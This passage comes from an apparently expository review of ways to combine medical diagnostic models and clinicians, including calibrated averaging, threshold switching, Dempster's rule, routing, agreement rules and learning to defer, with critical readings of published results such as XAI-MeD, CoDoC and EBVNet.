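Every fitted method greatly improved calibration. The plain average of the five networks had a calibration error of 0.397, because their training weighted positive cases more heavily, which inflated the scores. Calibrated averaging lowered the error to 0.013 and stacking lowered it to about 0.01, so nearly all the improvement came from recalibration.

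In the same experiment, EVA-X-S scored 0.828 alone and 0.822 when averaged with the other five networks, whose inflated scores dominated the combined probabilities. When Seelaboyina and Khan recalibrated all six before averaging, the result rose only to 0.823, so most of the loss must have come from adding five weaker networks. As with KG-DG's classifier, using the best model alone was hard to beat.

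All six of those models were deep networks. *Effectively fusing clinical knowledge and AI knowledge for reliable lung nodule diagnosis* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to combining a knowledge-based model with a deep network. The first stage of its system predicts eight features that radiologists use to describe a lung nodule, along with an initial diagnosis. The second stage refines the diagnosis using these predictions and the network's internal features. It can therefore respond to an individual clinical finding, whereas an ordinary combiner receives only each model's final probabilities.

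Neither the chest X-ray comparison nor the retinopathy comparison included the maximum rule, which takes the higher probability of disease. The rule did worse than averaging in the tuberculosis study from Benin. But *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) merged the scores of several breast images from one patient, and taking the highest score raised the area under the curve by 0.04 to 0.07 compared with averaging. Those scores were comparable because they came from the same kind of classifier, and a tumour may be visible in only one of the images. Neither condition holds when a network and a knowledge-driven classifier grade the same photograph.

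A combiner corrects only the overconfidence present in its training data. If the network was well calibrated at the first hospital and becomes overconfident at the second, the network's coefficient will be too high there. The second hospital would have to refit the combiner on its own labeled patients.

### Switching below a threshold

One-sided switching, as in the glaucoma system described earlier, uses a second model only when the default model's confidence falls below a threshold. The second model's confidence doesn't affect the choice, so overconfidence can't cause it to be chosen too often. But the method doesn't correct for overconfidence in the default model. If the default model's confidence never falls below 0.88, for example, and the threshold is 0.85, the second model is never used.

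Gehlot, Gupta and Gupta (2020), in *SDCT-AuxNetθ*, used this method to distinguish leukaemia cells from healthy ones. Their default was a small deep network, and the backup was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that used the features the network had learned. They tested the system on 2,586 cell images from 17 people. The network alone had an F1 score of 0.908, weighted by class size. The combined system scored 0.920 with a threshold of 0.6, 0.948 at 0.9 and 0.943 at 0.95.

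The researchers made this comparison on the test images, so 0.948 is probably a little too high. The best threshold can also be close to a bad one. The researchers trained seven versions of the system and took a majority vote. For one version, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered the F1 score from 0.917 to 0.848.

A more cautious design also checks the second model before using it. Tang and Zhao (2026), in *T-DuMpRa*, classify skin lesions with a deep network and a second path that compares each image with stored examples of each type of lesion. The second path affects the result only if all of these conditions hold:

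- The network's confidence is below a threshold.
- The second path's confidence is above a threshold of its own.
- The second path's first choice is well ahead of its runner-up.
- The two sets of probabilities differ by more than a set amount.
- The two diagnoses are different.

The software then reports a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. Otherwise, it keeps the network's answer. Tang and Zhao tuned the main thresholds on a tenth of the training images, separate from the test set.

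In their tests, using the gate instead of always mixing the two paths in fixed proportions raised accuracy from 89.7% to 90.2% but made calibration slightly worse. Most of the total improvement came from a change in how they trained the network, which raised its accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% before they added the second path. Adding the second path and gate without that change raised accuracy only to 88.8%.

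(The published mixing weights look reversed. The formula gives the network a weight of 0.9, though the text says that the mixture favours the second path. In one example, melanoma goes from 0.4 to 0.9, which is impossible if the network keeps nine tenths of the weight.)

The second path in T-DuMpRa contains no clinical rules, but the same gate could work with a knowledge-driven classifier. It would have stopped an overconfident classifier from replacing the correct answer of a reasonably sure network, which is one kind of harmful override. It would not help when the network is confidently wrong, because the gate would keep the network's answer.

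Whether to trust the default model can also change. *MedSAM2-Anatomy* (Garcia-Henao, Bünger and colleagues, 2026) reached this conclusion about segmentation, the task of outlining structures in a scan. It used a network specialised in anatomy to find each bone and a general-purpose network to outline it. The table shows the median overlap with outlines that experts had drawn or checked, averaged over the structures in each collection (1 is perfect).

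| Scans | Specialist alone | General network alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip MRI, the researchers' hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Shoulder CT, the researchers' hospital | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| CT, the specialist's own benchmark | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| MRI, the specialist's own benchmark | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The combination keeps the specialist's locations and discards its outlines. This helps on unfamiliar scans, where the specialist still finds the bone but outlines it badly. On scans like those it trained on, its outlines were the best available, so discarding them made the result worse. The researchers conclude that the best way to combine the models depends on how reliable the specialist is. The parallel with diagnosis is loose, since the specialist is itself a deep network and produces an outline rather than a diagnosis. The researchers also chose the combination method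 using some of the hospital scans they tested it on, so the results on those scans may overstate how well it works.

One part of their system doesn't use confidence. It rejects the specialist's outline of a left bone as anatomically implausible if the outline has less than 15% of the volume of the matching right bone. In a test on 30 structures, this check left 27 unchanged and improved the results for a badly failed scan, where the overlap for one thigh bone rose from 0.22 to 0.94.

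### Dempster's rule

Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets a model leave some of its belief uncommitted. A model might put 0.6 on moderate disease, 0.1 on mild disease and 0.3 on "any grade". The 0.3 stays undivided because there is no evidence for how to split it among the grades, which is different from giving each grade an equal share.

Dempster's rule combines two such sets of numbers by multiplying every entry in one by every entry in the other. It assigns each product to what the two entries have in common, so the product of "moderate" and "any grade" counts toward "moderate". If the entries contradict each other, the rule discards their product. It then divides the remaining products by their total so that they add up to 1.

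In 1979, Lotfi Zadeh criticised the rule with an example that people usually tell about two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The products are:

| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801, contradiction | 0.0099, contradiction |
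| First doctor: tumour (0.01) | 0.0099, contradiction | 0.0001, tumour |

The rule discards 0.9999 of the total and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself. The combined belief in a tumour is therefore 1, or complete certainty, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

Defenders of the rule, such as Rolf Haenni, reply that the conclusion follows from the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion and the second ruled out meningitis, each by giving it a probability of exactly zero. If both doctors are completely reliable, only a tumour is possible. Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same answer. On this view, the mistake is assuming that the doctors are never wrong.

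Shafer's remedy is to discount each source by its reliability before combining them. If each doctor is 90% reliable, the first doctor's numbers become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 for "any disease", and the second doctor's numbers change in the same way. The rule then gives 0.47 to meningitis, 0.47 to concussion, 0.01 to a tumour and 0.05 to "any disease", which is a sensible summary of a disagreement between two equally reliable doctors. Discounting requires an estimate of each source's reliability, which for diagnostic models means testing them on patients whose diagnoses are known.

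Another remedy, which Ronald Yager suggested in 1987, is to count contradictory products as uncommitted belief instead of discarding them. A tumour then gets 0.0001 and "any disease" gets 0.9999. This result reflects the conflict but gives no usable diagnosis.

Deep networks can supply the inputs. In evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, a network outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ for each diagnosis instead of softmax probabilities. With *K* possible diagnoses, its belief in diagnosis *k* and its uncommitted belief *u* are

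$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{K + \sum_j e_j}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_j e_j}$$

A network with no evidence has *u* = 1. In 2021, Zongbo Han and colleagues used Dempster's rule to combine several networks that estimate *u*, each using a different kind of data.

The rule does not stop an overconfident model from dominating. Suppose a retinopathy network has 45 units of evidence for mild disease and none for the other four grades. Its belief in mild disease is 0.90, with 0.10 uncommitted. A second model has 15 units for moderate disease only, so its belief in moderate disease is 0.75, with 0.25 uncommitted. The product of the two conflicting beliefs is 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.675, and the rule divides the remaining products by 1 − 0.675, or 0.325. The combined belief is 0.90 × 0.25 / 0.325, or 0.69, in mild disease and 0.75 × 0.10 / 0.325, or 0.23, in moderate disease.

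When each model puts all its evidence on a single diagnosis, Dempster's rule favors the diagnosis from the model with less uncommitted belief, so it gives the same answer as the higher-confidence rule. In this example, the combined uncommitted belief is 0.08, lower than either model's, although the models disagree. In 2024, Cai Xu and colleagues proposed averaging the evidence instead. That would leave 0.14 uncommitted here, which reflects the conflict better, but mild disease would still have the most belief, 0.64 against 0.21.

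The result therefore depends on whether the amount of evidence is trustworthy. The ultrasound comparison described earlier found that evidence-based networks were better calibrated than ordinary ones before temperature scaling, but worse after it. Maohao Shen and colleagues argued in 2024 that the uncertainty these networks output is a poor measure of what they have yet to learn, because it doesn't disappear even with unlimited training data. Ling Huang and colleagues applied Shafer's idea of discounting to outlining tumors. Their system learns from labeled scans how reliable each type of scan is for each kind of tissue. It is therefore also a trained combiner, and the reliability it learns at one hospital may not hold at another.

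### Routing in XAI-MeD

A routing system decides which model should handle which group of patients during development, before it sees a new patient. In XAI-MeD, Urooj and colleagues build a decision tree in which each branching point uses either a deep network or a knowledge-driven classifier. The method concentrates on a rare class, such as severe retinopathy, and works as follows:

1. It starts with all the training cases and calculates a score called the entropy imbalance gain for every available model.
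2. It picks the model with the highest gain and uses it to divide the cases into groups.
3. If the model does not separate out the rare class, the method keeps the group that contains the rare cases and returns to the first step.
4. If the model does separate it out, the method measures how mixed that group is. When the group is too mixed, it applies another model to it, and otherwise it stops.
5. If two models' gains are nearly equal, it compares their confidence scores with a threshold and picks the one that exceeds it.

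Confidence matters only in the last step, as a way to break ties. (The published steps don't cover what happens if both models exceed the threshold, or neither does.)

The Gini index measures how mixed a group is. It is 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the share of the group in class *i*. A group with 90% rare cases and 10% others has an index of 0.18, and an even split has 0.50.

The gain is harder to interpret. For each case *i*, the method measures how close its nearest neighbours of the same class are, which gives a local density. It divides each density by the class total to get a share γᵢ, then calculates the entropy of the class:

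$$\theta_r = -\sum_{i} \gamma_i \log_2 \gamma_i$$

The imbalance is the highest entropy of any class minus the average over all classes, and a model's gain is how much it reduces the imbalance compared with the raw data.

Suppose a common class has eight evenly spaced cases and a rare class has two. Their entropies are 3 and 1, so the imbalance is 3 minus their mean of 2, or 1. If the common cases are less evenly spaced in a model's representation of the data, their entropy might fall to 2.4. The imbalance is then 2.4 minus the new mean of 1.7, or 0.7, and the model's gain is 0.3. This calculation doesn't measure whether the model can tell the two classes apart. The gain may correlate with accuracy in practice, and the method does use accuracy on held-out cases to decide when to stop, but measuring each model's accuracy on the rare class directly would be easier to defend.

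For retinopathy, Urooj and colleagues used ten models, a network and a knowledge-driven classifier for each of the five grades. In the finished tree, a network first separates healthy retinas from the rest. Other networks identify mild and severe disease, and knowledge-driven classifiers identify moderate and proliferative disease. An overconfident network can't override a classifier here by reporting higher confidence. But the first network can still do harm, because a patient it wrongly labels healthy presumably never reaches the other models.

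Routing seems to have improved detection of the two most serious grades in photographs from unfamiliar collections, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The table shows F1 scores, in percent.

| | Severe (grade 3) | Proliferative (grade 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network alone | 45.2 | 51.8 |
| Combined system, as published for MedXAI | 50.1 | 57.3 |
| Combined system, as published for XAI-MeD | 56.01 | 62.4 |

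In MedXAI, Urooj and colleagues describe the gains as 10.8% and 10.6%. These are relative gains (50.1 is 10.8% higher than 45.2) and amount to 4.9 and 5.5 percentage points. The XAI-MeD results are 10.8 and 10.6 points above the network's, to within rounding. The method may have improved between the two papers, but more likely someone read the relative gains as percentage points and added them to the network's scores. The smaller gains are safer to quote. Neither comparison includes the knowledge-driven classifier alone, so that classifier might account for some or all of the improvement.

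The group's other main result concerns epilepsy. Before surgeons can remove the part of a child's brain where seizures begin, they have to find it. An expert looks through the hundred or so components of the child's brain scan, most of which are noise or normal activity, for the few that come from this seizure zone. Urooj and colleagues report that XAI-MeD located the zone with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 46.1% for a deep network and 75.0% for a knowledge baseline. It also left an expert about 18 components to review, compared with 43 for the knowledge baseline.

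The three accuracies match those in an earlier study of 52 children, *The expert's knowledge combined with AI outperforms AI alone*, and correspond to 44, 24 and 39 children. But that study did not choose between models by entropy imbalance gain. Its network labeled each component as noise or not noise, while a knowledge model scored how well the component fitted experts' descriptions of a seizure zone. The software marked a component as seizure zone in two situations:

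- The network did not call it noise, and the knowledge model classified it as seizure zone.
- The network called it noise, but the knowledge model classified it as seizure zone with a score above 0.9.

This is a fixed threshold rule, so the 84.6% is not evidence that gain-based routing works. In the later papers, Urooj and colleagues add gains of 0.22 for the knowledge model and 0.027 for the network, but the accuracies did not change.

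The comparison with the knowledge baseline, EPIK, is also weaker than Urooj and colleagues suggest in XAI-MeD. They write that the combined system significantly outperformed EPIK, but *The expert's knowledge combined with AI outperforms AI alone* reports a statistically insignificant difference in accuracy (p = 0.08). Among the 20 children under five, EPIK was more accurate than the combined system (90% against 80%). Urooj and colleagues also describe EPIK as the work of a clinical expert alone, but Banerjee, Kamboj and colleagues (2023) present it as an algorithm in *Automated seizure onset zone locator from resting-state functional MRI in drug-resistant epilepsy*.

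Neither comparison model was a component of the combined system. The network that got 46.1% had to distinguish noise, normal activity and seizure zone, whereas the combined system's network only had to recognise noise. The baseline applied six expert rules in sequence, whereas the combined system's knowledge model weighted four features. The study therefore shows that the combined system did much better than a network given the entire task, but not how much either of its models contributed.

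Its division of labour is still a good idea. About half the components were noise, which gave the network plenty of examples, and only 5.6% came from the seizure zone, where expert descriptions could make up for the shortage of examples. The decision did not use the network's confidence, so overconfidence could not favour the network's answer. However, the design depends heavily on the clinical features. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 50% without the feature that checks whether activity extends through the white matter.

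### The methods compared

| Method | What goes in | How it decides | Labeled patients needed after training | Can an overconfident model still dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-confidence rule | Each model's diagnosis and confidence score | Takes the higher score | None | Yes |
| Fixed weights | All probabilities | Takes the highest weighted total | Some, to tune the weights | Yes, if its weight is high enough |
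| Trained combiner | All probabilities, or the log-odds | Applies a fitted formula | More, especially for rare diseases | Less often, unless its overconfidence is new |
| One-sided switching | The default model's confidence and both diagnoses | Uses the second model below a threshold | Some, to set the threshold | The default can, but the second model can't |
| Gated fusion, as in T-DuMpRa | All probabilities | Mixes in the second model only if several conditions hold | Some, to set several thresholds | The default can, and the second model only when the default is unsure |
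| Dempster's rule | Beliefs, including an uncommitted part | Multiplies beliefs and discards contradictions | None, or some to estimate reliability | Yes, unless discounting is strong enough |
| Routing, as in XAI-MeD | The training cases and a pool of models | Sends each group of patients to a chosen model | Enough rare cases to build and check the tree | Not through its score, except in ties, but an early mistake in the tree may be final |

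## Referring disputed cases to a clinician

All the methods compared above give every patient an automatic diagnosis, however strongly the two models disagree. The software can instead report a diagnosis only when the models agree, and leave disputed cases to a clinician. An NHS mental health service in Yorkshire has been trying this with adults who may have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

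### An agreement rule for adult ADHD

Tachmazidis, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A hybrid AI approach for supporting clinical diagnosis*, developed the system using the records of 69 patients. They wrote the knowledge model after three interviews with a single expert on adult ADHD. Its rules rely heavily on DIVA, a structured interview that scores a person's symptoms in childhood and adulthood. In simplified form, they apply in this order:

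1. If the DIVA scores are below a threshold, the answer is "no".
2. If the patient has several signs of other problems that can look like ADHD, such as anxiety or heavy drinking, the answer is "expert".
3. If the DIVA scores are above the threshold, the answer is "yes".

The second model is a decision tree, which learns a series of simple questions about a patient's test scores. The researchers chose it over five other methods, none of them a deep network, because it was the most accurate and because clinicians can read and correct its rules. A later comparison included a small neural network, which was right 66% of the time, compared with 75% for the tree. So the system is an example of an agreement rule that doesn't involve a deep network.

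A "yes" or "no" stands only if both models give it:

| Decision tree | Knowledge model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Expert |
| Yes | Expert | Expert |
| No | Yes | Expert |
| No | No | No |
| No | Expert | Expert |

The rule doesn't use confidence scores, so an overconfident model gains no advantage. *Diagnosing attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using artificial intelligence* reports a larger test in 2023, with a retrained tree and the same knowledge model.

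| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 69 | 501 |
| Referred to an expert | 34 (49%) | 308 (61%) |
| Given a "yes" or "no" | 35 | 193 |
| "Yes" or "no" correct | 32 (91%) | 161 (83%) |
| Published overall accuracy | 95.7% | 93.6% |

The published accuracies count every referral as a correct answer. By that measure, a system that referred everyone would score 100%.

In 2023, the errors were mostly false positives. The system answered "yes" for 78 patients, and 26 of them did not have ADHD according to the clinicians. Only 6 of the 115 "no" answers were wrong. Because a third of the "yes" answers were wrong, they need checking, and Tachmazidis and colleagues suggest having a less senior clinician verify the automatic answers.

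The agreement requirement itself had surprisingly little effect. In 2020, the knowledge model alone answered for 38 patients and got 3 wrong. Requiring agreement with the tree sent three more patients to the expert, but the knowledge model's answers for those three were correct, so its three errors remained. In 2023, the requirement withheld 11 more answers, 6 wrong and 5 right. The other 297 referrals came from the knowledge model's own "expert" rule.

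One likely reason is that the knowledge model and the final 2023 tree both depend on the DIVA interview. The tree uses only two of the available measures, the DIVA attention scores for childhood and adulthood. If the interview gives a misleading picture of a patient, both models will probably make the same mistake.

### The same clinic under two rules

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients and has to decide whether each needs referral for treatment. Both models are right about 740 of them, only the knowledge-driven classifier is right about 110, only the network is right about 80, and neither is right about 70. Because there are only two possible answers, the models disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens for 190 patients. Suppose also that the more confident model is right in 60% of those disputed cases.

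| | Higher-confidence rule | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic diagnoses | 1,000 | 810 |
| Wrong automatic diagnoses | 146 | 70 |
| Wrong because both models made the same error | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong because of a harmful override | 76 | 0 |
| Cases for a clinician | 0 | 190 |

If clinicians diagnose 90% of the disputed cases correctly, they add 19 errors, which brings the agreement rule's total to 89, compared with 146 for the higher-confidence rule. The agreement rule leads to fewer errors as long as clinicians diagnose more than 60% of disputed cases correctly.

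Neither rule catches the 70 shared errors. If the two models' errors were independent, there would be only about 27 (15% of 18% of 1,000), so a developer can reduce the number by choosing models that rely on different evidence. When there are five possible grades instead of two answers, the models can also both be wrong but disagree, and the agreement rule would refer those patients. The clinic could at least estimate how common the remaining shared errors are by asking a clinician to review a random sample of the cases in which the models agree.

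### Referring when confidence is low

Software can also refer a patient whenever a single model's confidence falls below a threshold, as in one-sided switching but with a clinician in place of the second model. Wu and colleagues tried this with their own method for detecting Alzheimer's disease and depression from recorded speech. When they raised the threshold from 50% to 80%, accuracy on the remaining people rose from 80.0% to 92.0% for Alzheimer's disease and from 74.5% to 83.1% for depression, so about one in six of the high-confidence answers about depression was still wrong. They don't report how many people fell below the higher threshold, so the number of referrals it would require is unknown.

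Those remaining errors are the main weakness of the method. A threshold of 0.80 releases any wrong diagnosis that scores above it. A threshold can also refer the wrong patients. Biswas and colleagues' retinopathy network was more confident, on average, about the mild cases it got wrong than about those it got right. For mild disease, a threshold between the two averages would tend to refer the correct diagnoses and release the wrong ones.

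An agreement rule can catch some confident errors. In the example at the start, the network was 93% confident that a woman with mild disease was healthy. A clinic using a threshold of 0.90 on the network's score would have sent her home, while one using the agreement rule would have referred her because the classifier disagreed. But if both models had reported "no retinopathy" at 0.55, only the threshold would have led to a referral. A clinic can use both tests and refer patients whose results fail either, though this means more referrals.

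### Learning to defer

A low confidence score suggests that the model may be wrong, but it doesn't show that a clinician would do better. Learning to defer accounts for the accuracy of both. It trains a referral model on past patients for whom the developers have the software's diagnosis, the clinician's own diagnosis and the confirmed diagnosis.

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published an influential version in 2020. For a patient with data *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the software's diagnosis, *e*(*x*) the clinician's and *y* the true one. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the software refers the patient and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c* be the cost of a referral, measured in errors. A version of the objective with a fixed cost for each referral is to choose the *r* that minimises

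$$P\bigl(h(x)\neq y,\; r(x)=0\bigr) + P\bigl(e(x)\neq y,\; r(x)=1\bigr) + c\,P\bigl(r(x)=1\bigr)$$

The three terms are the software's errors on the patients it keeps, the clinician's errors on the patients who are referred, and the cost of the referrals. For any one patient, keeping the case has an expected cost of 1 minus the software's chance of being right. Referring it costs 1 minus the clinician's chance of being right, plus *c*. The best policy is therefore to refer when

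$$P\bigl(e(x)=y \mid x\bigr) - P\bigl(h(x)=y \mid x\bigr) > c$$

Suppose *c* is 0.05, which means that the clinic will accept up to 20 referrals to prevent one error, and consider two photographs:

| Photograph | Software's chance of being right | Clinician's chance of being right | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Sharp, with faint new vessels | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

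The best policy refers only the sharp photograph, because the clinician can't see much in the blurred one either. A confidence threshold of 0.80 would do the reverse, even with perfectly calibrated scores. (A clinic might sensibly ask for a new photograph of the blurred eye, but that is a third option, outside this formula.)

The same reasoning extends to a system with two models. The software would estimate how likely the network, the classifier and the clinician each are to be right about the patient, subtract *c* from the clinician's figure, and choose whichever of the three has the highest figure.

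Some developers train the diagnostic model and the referral model together, so that the diagnostic model can specialise in cases clinicians find hard. Others leave the diagnostic model fixed. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of diagnostic uncertainty to learning to defer. In a test on diagnosing fluid around the lungs, the methods with and without this estimate both reached an F1 score of 0.96, but the one with it referred 36% of patients instead of 69%.

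### When confidence alone is enough

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out when the simpler method, deferring on confidence alone, performs as well as more complex ones. They studied cascades, in which a small model handles the easy cases and passes the others to a larger one. The mathematics is the same if a clinician replaces the larger model.

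A confidence threshold is as good as the best policy if ranking patients by the first model's chance of being right puts them in the same order as ranking them by how far that chance exceeds the second decision-maker's. This happens, for example, if the second decision-maker is equally accurate on every patient, as a clinician who was always right would be. C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of when a classifier should decline to answer corresponds to the case of the always-right clinician.

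Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the threshold can fail:

- **The second decision-maker is a specialist.** The threshold sends over cases outside the specialty, where the specialist may do worse than the first model.
- **The labels are unreliable.** If nobody can predict the recorded answer, a second opinion adds cost but no accuracy.
- **The data have changed.** The first model's confidence may no longer show where it needs help.

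All three can occur in medicine. For example, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring and reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the network was better at diagnosing early disease. A separate decision model chose between them, which reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

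To test the first situation, Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with a larger network that specialised in dogs. The threshold did poorly when the specialist had seen only 2% or 4% of the non-dog training images, because it kept receiving pictures of other things. The researchers got better results by comparing the two networks' confidence and passing on an image if

$$\max_k p^{(2)}_k(x) - \max_k p^{(1)}_k(x) > c$$

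The left side is the second network's confidence minus the first network's. With *c* = 0, this is the higher-confidence rule. The experiment is some of the best evidence for the rule, but two conditions helped. One model was a specialist, and both were softmax networks, so their scores were more likely to be comparable than those of a network and a set of clinical rules. Comparing confidence added little when the second network had trained on all the images.

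The comparison requires running both models on every image, which a cascade is meant to avoid (though this doesn't matter for a diagnostic system that runs both anyway). Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore also trained a small network to predict from the first model's probabilities whether the second would do better. The network beat the threshold in all three situations. But in a harder version of the dog test, it badly overfitted its training cases, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. A hospital with a few hundred labeled patients could easily have the same problem.

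### CoDoC

CoDoC, developed by Google researchers, is probably the best-known medical system of this kind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues first described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in July 2023. CoDoC works with a diagnostic model that nobody may alter, which is common in medicine because regulators approve a fixed version.

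CoDoC needs only three facts about each past patient: the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the clinician and the model are right at each score, and smooths the estimates so that a few unusual patients don't distort them. It then finds the range of scores in which the clinician does better, and refers new patients whose scores fall in that range to the clinician. A setting controls how much weight missed disease has compared with false alarms.

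The researchers tested CoDoC on historical mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two readers normally examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The table shows the share of cancers each method detected and the share of women without cancer it cleared.

| Method | Cancers detected | Women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
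| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The researchers report a 25% drop in false alarms in their summary, but the rates in the table fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, a drop of about a fifth. In a US test on 7,074 examinations, CoDoC matched the radiologists' detection rate of 96.7%, a figure based on only about 30 cancers, and raised the share of women correctly cleared from 84.5% to 90.9%.

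For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues combined five commercial products with radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three products without missing significantly more disease, but it did not improve on the two most accurate ones. To test whether a better referral rule could have helped, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten score ranges and trained it on the test patients. Even with that unfair advantage, it barely improved on the two products, so no referral rule based only on their confidence scores could have done much better.

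CoDoC handles overconfidence better than a fixed threshold does. If a model's answers with a confidence score of 0.95 are often wrong and clinicians do better on those patients, CoDoC can learn to refer them. But it treats all patients with the same score alike, so it still misses a rare confident error when most answers with that score are correct.

CoDoC also worked in a new hospital system after the researchers refitted the referral step on 8,783 local examinations. They left the diagnostic model unchanged, although it was less accurate there. Compared with radiologists working alone, CoDoC reduced the number of women called back from 127 to 96 per 1,000, with a similar detection rate and 55% fewer readings.

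### What happens when real clinicians take over

The CoDoC tests used readings that clinicians had already made, which assumes that a radiologist would read a referred case exactly as before. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who decided on treatment for patients with sudden breathing failure. Each clinician worked through three written cases without AI and six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

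When the model was wrong, clinicians who saw its predictions made the correct decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working without AI. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But when clinicians saw the message instead of a prediction, they withheld needed treatment significantly more often than clinicians without AI, especially if they had not used AI at work before. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although all of them had confirmed in advance that it did not mean this.

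This was close to a best case for deferral, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would hide only some of the wrong ones. When two models disagree, a referral could show the clinician both diagnoses and the findings behind them instead of withholding a prediction. The experiment didn't test that, and clinicians might follow whichever model looks more confident.

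*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The diagnostic model was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the two, was also right 92.0% of the time. Adding a third option, sending the case to a radiologist who could see the model's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

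That is a large gain, given that radiologists who always saw the output were right only 92.3% of the time. A version of the referral model that received only the name of the finding, without the image or the model's output, did just as well. It can't have recognised difficult X-rays, so it must have learned which option works best for each finding. The researchers also had to pool up to ten radiologists into one average reader. The result should be confirmed on a larger collection before anyone relies on it.

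A study that used AI during actual breast screening had a less favourable result than the CoDoC simulation. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations because the software had cleared the low-risk ones. They found 15% more cancers but also called back nearly 15% more women, whereas CoDoC had reduced callbacks on historical data.

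*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews other recent studies and takes a pessimistic view of relying on confidence. It reports that models rarely decline to answer in the cases that matter clinically. It also cites a 2025 study by Fanconi and van der Schaar, in which using confidence to pass medical questions along a cascade did not make the system more cost-efficient.

### Weighing a pathologist's confidence against a network's

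Software can combine its prediction with the clinician's opinion instead of handing over the decision. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A deep learning model and human-machine fusion*, did this with EBVNet, a deep network that checks stomach cancer slides for signs of Epstein–Barr virus. About 9% of stomach cancers carry the virus, and these may respond unusually well to immunotherapy.

Each pathologist rated a slide from 1 ("surely" no virus) to 5 ("surely" virus). The researchers converted the ratings to probabilities of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, and stopped short of 0 and 1 because people can be overconfident. The combined probability is

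$$p_f = \alpha\, p_m + (1-\alpha)\, p_h, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1/u_m}{1/u_m + 1/u_h}$$

Here *p*ₘ is the network's probability that the virus is present, and *p*ₕ is the pathologist's. The uncertainty *u* of each is its entropy, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.50 and falls to zero at 0 and 1.

Suppose the network gives a slide a 0.95 probability of containing the virus, and the pathologist is sure there is no virus, which counts as a probability of 0.20. The uncertainties are 0.20 for the network and 0.50 for the pathologist, so the network gets a weight of 0.72. The combined probability is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.20, or about 0.74, which favours the presence of the virus.

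With a cut-off of 0.50, this formula always sides with whichever of the two is more confident, because that one has both the larger weight and the probability further from 0.50. It is therefore the higher-confidence rule again, with the pathologist's confidence capped at 0.80. An overconfident network can override a pathologist who is sure and correct. (Zheng and colleagues chose EBVNet's cut-off from their training data, so their actual decisions may differ from those at 0.50.)

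Even so, the combination worked well on two outside collections. The table shows areas under the ROC curve, with the range across six pathologists.

| | 417 slides from several hospitals | 258 slides from a public collection |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists alone | 0.782 to 0.821 | 0.629 to 0.737 |
| EBVNet alone | 0.941 | 0.895 |
| EBVNet with one pathologist | 0.945 to 0.969 | 0.915 to 0.939 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pathologists, because the researchers calculated the pathologists' areas under the curve from yes-or-no answers but EBVNet's from probabilities. The improvement over EBVNet alone was statistically significant for four of the six pathologists in the first collection and two in the second.

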